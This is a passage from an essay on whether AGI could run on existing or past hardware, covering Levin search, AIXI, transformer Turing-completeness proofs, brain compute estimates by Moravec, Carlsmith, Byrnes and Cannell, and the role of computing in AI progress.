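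Levin search is as fast as the best possible program up to a constant factor, because 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the problem. Complexity theory normally ignores constant factors, but this one can be enormous. If the best program is only 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen typed letters, and runs in a millionth of a second, Levin search would take about 4 × 10^16 years, which makes it useless in practice despite meeting the theoretical standard of efficiency.

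The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent, in 2000. An AIXI agent considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average reward across them. This defines the best action in any computable environment, given those weights. No computer can carry out the definition exactly, because no program can determine in every case whether another program will produce the observations or run forever without doing so.

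Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per action. It needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps to choose each action, so no computer could run it even with a limit of 1,000 bits. Researchers have built rough approximations that can play simple games.

In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) grants that larger models and more computing will eventually produce AGI, but remarks that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". This applies even more to Levin search, which will eventually find a solution if one exists but can take far too long to be practical.

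### Memory

Storage is the other limit on a real computer. Engineers can extend it, but not indefinitely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A program that needs a terabyte of memory will not run on a machine with a gigabyte unless it can keep the rest of its data elsewhere, such as on a disk, and fetching that data takes time.

Some programs can use less memory by running longer. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done this way in about √(*t* log *t*) memory. For 10^15 steps, that is roughly 200 million squares of tape, ignoring constant factors. The best general result of the previous fifty years was *t*/log *t*, or about 20 trillion squares.

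Williams divided the computation into blocks of consecutive steps. A machine can compute each block using only the results of a few earlier blocks, which in turn depend on a few blocks before them. It can therefore discard results and recompute them when needed. The obvious way of doing this saves no memory, because the machine has to hold a partial result for every level of the chain. Williams solved this with a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same memory across levels.

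The theorem is of little practical help when memory is short. The machine recomputes the same blocks repeatedly, which can take far longer than the original computation. The limit also applies only to working memory, so the machine must still be able to read its whole input, which for an AI system would include all the learned parameters.

### The same model on a slow machine and a fast one

A language model with 10^12 parameters produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Each token takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up a terabyte.

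Suppose a computer does a million operations a second and has a terabyte disk. It can run the model and will give exactly the same answers as any other machine that does the same arithmetic. But each token will take two million seconds, or 23 days, and a 1,000-token answer will take 63 years. At 10^15 operations a second, the arithmetic for a token takes 2 milliseconds, and for the whole answer, 2 seconds.

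| | 10^6 operations a second | 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for one token | 23 days | 2 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for 1,000 tokens | 63 years | 2 seconds |
| Data rate needed to keep up | 500 kilobytes a second | 500 terabytes a second |

The last row shows why the fast machine will not finish in 2 seconds. A model of this kind uses every parameter to produce each token. The processor cannot hold a terabyte next to its arithmetic circuits, so it has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. The slow machine needs only half a megabyte a second, which an ordinary disk can supply, but to finish in 2 seconds the fast machine would need 500 terabytes a second.

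If its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre processor of that speed, reading the parameters takes a quarter of a second for each token, 125 times as long as the arithmetic. The 1,000-token answer takes about four minutes. The arithmetic circuits are idle for more than 99 per cent of that time, so doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

A terabyte is also more than one processor's fast memory usually holds, so engineers split the parameters across several processors. Eight processors can read their shares in parallel, up to eight times faster than one could read them all, but they also have eight times the arithmetic capacity, most of which still goes unused. They also have to exchange results.

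The usual remedy is to produce many answers at once. Once a parameter has arrived, the processor can use it for 125 conversations in the time it would otherwise spend waiting. This makes each answer much cheaper, but it doesn't speed up any one answer, because the model must finish each token before starting the next. This is less of a problem in training, because the text already exists and the processor can work on many tokens together.

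Comparing a computer with a brain by operations per second alone can be misleading. A machine that can do arithmetic quickly enough might still think slowly because it cannot move data fast enough.

### Language models as universal computers

Transformers, the design behind most language models, are Turing-complete under certain assumptions. A transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, the last of which produces the next token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text gather information from earlier positions. Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer cannot repeat a step as often as a problem requires before it produces that token. But the model adds each token to the text and reads it back, so the text can serve as the tape of a Turing machine.

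Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló gave the first proof that transformers are Turing complete in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Their transformer imitates one step of a Turing machine with each output. It never rewrites a tape, so it finds the symbol under the head by using attention to look up what the machine last wrote on that square. The proof allows an unlimited number of steps and assumes that the transformer calculates with unlimited precision, which no real processor does.

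In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made a more realistic assumption, letting precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, or about 20 binary digits for a million tokens. Under this assumption, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps before it answers cannot solve some simple problems, such as whether a route connects two points in a network, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, it can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

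These proofs are about transformers whose parameters the researchers chose. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, is also computationally universal when connected to an external memory. He used prompts to make it simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini then removed the separate memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They wrote a universal program as 2,027 rules for reading symbols at the front of a string and adding others at the end, much as a cyclic tag system does. With a suitable prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The model is universal only if it always chooses its most likely token and the string can grow without limit, although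 the model processes only a small part of the string at a time.

Later work has removed some of the remaining assumptions. In *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that neither the precision nor the number of parameters has to grow. The transformer only needs a context window about as long as the memory of the machine it imitates. Several earlier proofs had also assumed that attention could pick out a single position. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Hongjian Jiang, Michael Hahn, Georg Zetzsche and colleagues proved the result for the form of attention that real models use, which averages over many positions.

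So the design of language models doesn't rule out any kind of computation, provided that they can write out enough intermediate steps. But this is a weak point in their favor, because Rule 110 has the same property. Running a program this way is also very inefficient. If the model with 10^12 parameters applied one simple rule per token, each application would take 2 × 10^12 operations, while an ordinary processor would need only a handful.

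### Expressing a program and learning it

A proof of Turing completeness shows that, for any program, some choice of parameters or prompt would make the model run it. Training has to find that choice from examples, and it may fail even when a good choice exists.

Suppose somebody secretly picks 50 positions in a string of 100 binary digits, and the task is to say whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. A small network could do this perfectly if somebody set its parameters by hand. Training usually makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that improves the answers. But on random strings, an odd-or-even rule that gets just one of the positions wrong is right exactly half the time, so a nearly correct rule scores no better than guessing. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the positions.

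The task is easy with a different method, which treats each example as an equation about which positions count. A little over 100 examples are normally enough for a computer to solve the equations, using around a million operations. Training can also succeed if the examples show a running tally after each digit, because the model can then learn one position at a time. The first approach changes the learning method and the second changes the data, but the program to be found stays the same, and the hardware could too.

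Turing completeness is therefore a poor test of whether a way of building AI could lead to AGI. One could generate random Turing machines, try each on the data and keep the best. That method would eventually find any program, but it would be far too slow to be practical. Transformers are useful because training finds good parameters for many tasks at an affordable cost. The evidence for this comes from experiments, and proofs of universality don't explain why training works.

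### Can anyone judge a program apart from its machine?

Bennett objects to treating intelligence as a property of software. He writes *f*₁ for an AI program, *f*₂ for the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and *f*₃ for the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Success is then *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)). Changing the hardware can change the result even if the program stays the same, so Bennett considers it pointless to make claims about success from the program alone. Descartes thought that the pineal gland connected the mind to the body, and Bennett thinks AI researchers have given a Turing machine the same role. He therefore calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism".

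Bennett's best evidence concerns a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter. It adds up how well an agent does in all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones, which a short program can describe. But the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, as Bennett puts it, a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal by this measure.

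The standard reply is that universal machines differ only by a bounded amount. Aaronson explains that for any two universal programming languages, the shortest programs for the same output differ in length by at most a constant. That constant is the length of an interpreter written in one language that runs programs written in the other. Running times also differ by limited factors between ordinary machines, as they do for the multitape Turing machines that Hennie and Stearns studied.

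This reply doesn't work for Legg and Hutter's measure. Each extra binary digit halves an environment's weight, so an interpreter of only 100 digits could change the weight by a factor of about 10^30. Bennett is right that the measure needs a further reason to prefer one universal machine to another.

The reply works for the question of whether AGI is a program. With an interpreter, one processor can run code written for another and produce the same outputs. Moving a bad chess program to another ordinary computer can make it good only by giving it more time or memory to choose its moves.

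That exception is important, and Bennett's objection is strong here. He mentions the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Under that definition, speed is part of intelligence. In the example, the model with 10^12 parameters gives the same 1,000-token answer on both machines, but the slower machine takes 63 years, which is too late if the question was how to treat a patient.

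## How much computing does a human-level mind need to run?

Step 5 of the argument is true only if some AGI program would run at a useful speed on existing computers. The human brain is the only system known to do the full range of human intellectual work, so nearly all estimates of the necessary speed and memory start from it.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you have ever seen is made of steel. If you can work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel, you know a number that is enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

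### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output cable has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs did a similar job, and Moravec knew what it cost them:

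- One detection takes about 100 computer instructions, so a million detections take 100 million.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

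Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a hundredth or a thousandth would sound just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

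Carlsmith also points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, since it can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately than older models seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher requirement, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

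### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith considered four methods and gave most weight to counting the signals between neurons. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model of how one arriving spike affects the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. He allowed up to 100 in case the process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

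A program must also compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, this again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning and slower chemical signals add to the total, but Carlsmith doubts that they dominate it, partly because they work on longer timescales.

These numbers could be too low or too high. One neural network trained to imitate a single neuron was so large that using it for every neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing.

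His other three methods are rougher:

- **Matching part of the brain's function.** An image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per image needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match the ten images a second that people can recognise. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith supposed that a fully human-level classifier would need 100 times as much, and that the task occupies between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. The whole brain then comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls his values for these assumptions "very made-up".
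- **Energy.** Erasing a binary digit takes a minimum amount of energy, a rule known as Landauer's principle. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain need not work by anything like FLOP.
- **Communication.** The research group AI Impacts compared the brain's signal traffic with that of supercomputers and arrived at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A similar comparison with a single graphics processor, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests 10^14 or less. Carlsmith did not check either.

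He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a mind needs more than 10^21. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus among them.

Later authors often start from his figure, so their agreement with it isn't independent evidence. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 but describes this as a unit of measurement, not a claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

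### Simulating the brain in more detail

A program needs far more computing power if it has to copy the brain's biology. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail.

| What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
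|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spikes of every neuron | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each part of every neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Small molecules involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Every molecule separately | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spikes is higher than Carlsmith's because they assumed 10^15 connections and a thousand time steps a second. Carlsmith counted work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens at most once a second.

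Nobody knows which row is right. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists as unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. But an AGI need not be a faithful emulation, and a program that doesn't copy neurons at all could need less computing than the top row gives. It might also need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s if programmers never discover how the brain manages with so little computing.

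### How much less might be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues for a low estimate. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run, at human speed, an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for a few years after researchers learn how to build such an AGI.

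Byrnes began with Carlsmith's count of spikes and chose values near the bottom of each range, 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals a second and 1 FLOP for each. He then argued that even this estimate is too high, because imitating neurons takes more computing than performing the same function without imitating them. Similarly, a laptop takes far longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly.

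He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly accurate emulator had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a clock speed a thousand times higher. Less accurate emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes thinks that understanding the brain's methods would cut the computing needed by a factor of perhaps 100, but says he isn't justifying the number. The example shows that large reductions are possible when programmers know what a machine is for and which details they can ignore. Programmers mostly don't know this about the brain, and Byrnes's main doubt about his estimate is that researchers might miss some principle the brain relies on and compensate with brute force. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were far less optimistic. Their median estimate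 for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several thousand times the speed of Byrnes's graphics card.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has given much lower estimates. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably write a program that thinks at human level and speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

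Byrnes could find no written justification for either claim. One objection to the first is that vision takes too much arithmetic for a 286. A 640-by-480 video at 30 frames a second has about 9 million pixels a second, while a 286 typically ran at around 10 million clock cycles a second and needed several cycles for most instructions. This objection doesn't apply to a machine that only reads and writes text, but such a machine would still have to fit in the 16 megabytes of memory that a 286 can address. That is about an eighth of what Turing guessed a machine would need for the imitation game. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind to store enough knowledge about it in so little memory.

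Chess offers some support for low figures. Christiano observed in 2018 that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat any human player. By Byrnes's rough count, a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Evolution never selected people for chess, or for physics or programming, so those tasks too may need much less computing than the brain uses for them. But chess has fixed rules and a tiny world, and nobody knows how much of this reduction would carry over to science.

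### Is the brain already near the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that large savings are unlikely because the brain is already about as efficient as physics allows for a machine of its size and power. Most of the brain is wiring, and Cannell models each wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile passes a bit to the next and must use at least Landauer's minimum energy to do so. On this model, the wiring should use up to about one watt of the brain's total, which he puts at 10 watts. He reaches a similar figure for the synapses.

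He also argues that the brain's methods are efficient. People can recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only about a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next. And artificial networks trained to see developed features much like those in the visual cortex.

The argument about wires now looks weak. Cannell helped fund a prize for the best criticisms of it, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results. Byrnes, one of the winners, replied that a wire isn't a chain of copying devices. The voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises everywhere at practically the same time, so no part has to copy a bit from its neighbour.

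Another participant calculated that 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules as heat per bit per millimetre (one femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). That is about one two-hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as a lower limit. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

Even if Cannell were right about energy, an AGI could still need fewer operations than a brain. A brain might use the least possible energy for each operation and still do a thousand times more operations than physics or programming requires. Cannell grants a strong case that the brain is inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Energy use also limits a data centre less than an animal. Byrnes calculated that electricity for a machine using a thousand times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour.

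Cannell argues that if the brain is near the physical limit, it can't be doing much more computation than a modern graphics processor, so he does not conclude that AGI is out of reach for current hardware. He estimated that one graphics processor from 2021 was fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but did not have enough memory.

### How much memory?

Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. Cannell's estimate of 2 × 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each gives about the same total. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of spiking neurons is 80 times higher than Moravec's because they assumed ten times as many synapses and eight bytes for each. Four of those bytes record what the synapse connects to.

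Estimates of what people remember are far lower. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1986 study by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who used memory experiments to estimate that people retain about 2 bits per second while awake. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this comes to about 10^9 bits, the same figure Turing guessed for the imitation game.

Byrnes took a similar approach, supposing that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores roughly what a large language model knows, which he put at 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the estimate from counting synapses. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. That amount would no longer fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his forecast.

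In the comments on Byrnes's post, Cannell objected that a network that runs efficiently never stores its information compactly. The brain keeps many copies of what it knows close to where it uses them, which takes more synapses but less work per thought. Cannell estimated that a model with 10^14 synapses would have to read about 10^14 bytes a second, 100 times what an RTX 4090 can deliver.

Byrnes replied that if the brain saved work in this way, it should need less computation to think than a compact language model does. By his estimate, one training step of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, while the corresponding part of the cortex uses ten times as much in the third of a second it takes to have a thought. The comparison assumes that one GPT-3 step accomplishes about as much as one human thought, which Cannell would not accept.

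Memory is already a harder problem than arithmetic for people who simulate neurons. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whom Carlsmith cites, reported that his brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so the program recalculated the brain's wiring at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise report that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does.

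### McCarthy's claim in numbers

McCarthy thought that the computers of the late 1970s were fast enough for human-level AI. One of the fastest, the Cray-1, could do about 1.6 × 10^8 floating-point operations a second at its peak. If a mind needs 10^14 operations a second, the Cray-1 would have taken 10^14 ÷ (1.6 × 10^8) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days, to produce one second of thought. If a mind needs 10^15, it would have taken about 72 days.

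The Cray-1 also had at most 8 megabytes of main memory, a sixteenth of Turing's guess and less than a thousandth of Byrnes's lower figure. Few AI researchers had a machine like it. According to Moravec, the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. At that speed, a second of thought that requires 10^14 operations would take about three years.

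McCarthy could still be right if an AGI program can be about a million times more efficient than the brain-based estimates suggest. He might not have found this absurd, since he believed Deep Blue used many millions of times more computation than it needed because it searched without understanding. Yudkowsky's guess about home computers implies a similar gain in efficiency, since a 1995 personal computer ran about 30 million instructions a second and was slower than a Cray-1. But no one has shown how to write such a program, and every brain-based estimate above counts against it, so McCarthy's claim is probably false.

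### The computers of 2026

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a current graphics card for gaming PCs, does about 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the lower precision that AI programs normally use.

| | FLOP/s | Memory | One second of thought at 10^14 FLOP/s | One second of thought at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 8 megabytes | 7 days | 72 days |
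| RTX 5090 | 10^14 | 32 gigabytes | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| B200 | 2 × 10^15 | 192 gigabytes | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

These times assume the chip is always busy, which it would not be. If a mind needs one byte per synapse, its 100 terabytes would fill the memory of about 520 B200s. Each B200 can read through its memory about 40 times a second, so together they could update every synapse that often. This may be enough for a brain whose neurons spike once a second or less, but it would be too slow if the exact timing of spikes matters.

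A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and 19,000 terabytes of memory. That is above the top of Carlsmith's central range and above Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a network of spiking neurons. A simulation of the electrical state of every part of every neuron would fit in the memory but run about 50 times slower than a real brain. Simulating every molecule would take more than 10^15 years for each second of thought.

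So step 5 is probably true of the largest computers in 2026, unless thinking depends on chemistry inside neurons that no simpler calculation can reproduce. Whether it is true of a gaming PC depends mainly on whether Byrnes or Cannell is right about memory.

### What today's models need

AI models provide evidence that doesn't depend on the brain. The developers of the strongest models don't publish their size, but some other developers let anyone download their models' parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Writing 100 tokens a second, many times faster than a person talks, takes 6.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a sixteenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. If one of the models of unpublished size used thirty times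 as many parameters per token, it would need about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s at that speed, still well inside Carlsmith's range.

The memory requirement is modest too, since a terabyte of parameters fits on six B200s.

Models often write a lot of text before they answer a hard question, so their computation per second can understate the total a task needs. If Kimi K2 wrote ten million tokens on one problem, it would use 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in about 11 minutes.

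Language models can write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, so much skilled intellectual work evidently takes less arithmetic than the brain-based estimates suggest. This makes it more plausible that an AGI could run on a few chips, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks that models still do badly could be the ones that need the most computing.

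## Could the program have been found without large computers?

Even if a gaming PC could run an AGI, somebody would have to discover the program first, and the search might take far more computing than a gaming PC can do. The 100-billion-parameter system described earlier could run on a single processor, but training it on that processor would take about 190 years.

### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed writing a simple program that could learn, rather than having sixty programmers write a mind by hand. The experimenter would teach the program, see how well it did, then change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the program's structure as the genes, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of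 a change to fix it. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success.

This kind of search uses a lot of computing because each candidate must be taught before anyone can judge it. Turing assumed that teaching one would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If an experimenter had to test 1,000 candidates one after another and each took ten years to teach, the search would last 10,000 years. A machine that learned a thousand times faster would cut that to ten years, provided the lessons didn't depend on a human teacher, who can't speed up.

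Turing also noticed that rewards and punishments are a slow way to teach. A pupil who learns only from them receives, roughly, at most one binary digit of information from each. At one a second, it would take about 32 years to convey the 10^9 binary digits that Turing thought a machine needed for the imitation game. He therefore wanted a second channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

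Language model developers found another way round this limit. Each token in the training text is one of roughly 100,000 possibilities, so it can give the model up to 17 bits of information without a teacher present. But a model needs trillions of tokens, and only a large computer can process that many in a reasonable time.

### The DNA argument

Deutsch gave a reason to think the search could be short. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he argued that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that the answer can't be very difficult, and that a single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

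He is right that the description is short. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes. About 35 million single letters differ from the chimpanzee's, and some stretches exist in only one of the two species. A file listing all the differences would take tens of megabytes, and most of them probably have nothing to do with thinking.

However, the file describes changes to an ape. A ten-line change can give an operating system a new ability, but the lines are useless without the millions they modify. When Deutsch wrote his essay, nobody could program a machine to see, move and learn as well as a chimpanzee. Even if an AGI doesn't need those abilities, as Deutsch might reply, the human changes work by altering a brain that already has them, so we can infer little from the length of the changes about how long a program written from scratch would have to be.

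A short description can also be very hard to find. If only 50 of the 35 million letter changes mattered, somebody with a list of all 35 million would still have about 10^313 ways to choose 50 of them. Evolution avoided a blind search by keeping changes that helped, but its search was still enormous. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any one time during the past six million years, and each brain did 10^14 FLOP/s, together they did about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would need about 300,000 years to do as much. This rough estimate covers only the last step, from ape to human.

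Someone who understood what the changes do could skip nearly all of that work, which is what Deutsch hopes for. But the length of an idea doesn't predict how soon people will find it. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and people had watched the planets for thousands of years before anyone wrote it down.

### Faster machines and the pace of AI

Moravec came to disagree with McCarthy while McCarthy was his adviser. McCarthy joked that the missing theoretical breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he was then trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of images. The laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow to do even that in real time. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that McCarthy's kind of view can seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because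 eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data a second.

Moravec thought that the speed of researchers' machines explained much of AI's history. The power available to each AI program stayed at about a million instructions a second for thirty years, then began to double every year in 1990 and reached 500 million by 1998. During the 1990s, computers began to recognise speech and steer vans along roads. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 million instructions a second, and would have taken nearly five years at the earlier speed of one million.

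Faster machines also changed how researchers wrote programs. At 10 million instructions a second, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later programs learned everything from examples.

This evidence is suggestive, but ideas and funding also changed in the 1990s. Computer chess is a useful comparison because chess programmers had access to the largest computers throughout the thirty years when other AI researchers did not. Chess programs improved steadily, from feeble play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. Moravec credits a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore, and a handful of good ideas that programmers picked out from a larger number by trial and error. But chess is unusually easy to write down and score,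 which may partly explain the progress.

Goertzel made a more limited claim in his 2012 reply to Deutsch. He granted that old hardware might be able to run an AGI, but said slow machines had slowed experiments. A trial run of 10^15 operations takes one second on a current data-centre chip. On a machine that does a million operations a second, it takes 32 years, so a researcher could finish about one in a career. Goertzel's point is compatible with Deutsch's belief that an idea is missing, since people often get ideas by seeing what fails.

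### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of computing is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over seventy years, general methods that can use more computing have beaten methods that rely on what people know about a task. He says that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, while computing gets cheaper and a simpler method that uses much more of it wins.

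His examples come from four fields:

- **Chess.** Most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions.
- **Go.** Researchers spent great effort on avoiding search. Programs succeeded about twenty years later than in chess, by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech.** In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them.
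- **Vision.** Programmers once specified edges and shapes for programs to look for. Neural networks now learn what to look for, and perform much better.

McCarthy blamed Deep Blue's need for brute force on a lack of understanding. Sutton would reply that the researchers who tried to supply that understanding lost to brute force. Both could be right, since an efficient program might exist and still be harder to find than an inefficient one.

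The essay doesn't show that ideas are unimportant, since somebody had to invent each of the general methods, and plenty of methods gain little from more computing. Like Deutsch, Sutton wants programs "that can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. But the two disagree about whether someone must first explain how discovery works.

### A method that waited for its hardware

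Neural networks help show what hardware contributes. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out which way to change each parameter in training. It starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change to each parameter would alter that error. Researchers worked out versions of the method in the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

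The method became dominant only after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its developers trained its 60 million parameters on 1.2 million images, using two gaming graphics cards for about six days. The training took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1986, would have needed about eight years at its peak speed. The workstations that most AI researchers used then, which ran about a million instructions per second, would have needed about 16,000 years.

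In 1986, researchers lacked more than hardware. Nobody had a million labelled photographs, and networks with many layers trained badly because the calculated changes shrank towards zero or grew out of control as they passed back through the layers. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, stresses this second problem, writing that even in 2007 there was no standard way to get better results by using much more computing. The leading entry that year in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the answers of 107 models because training one larger model didn't help much.

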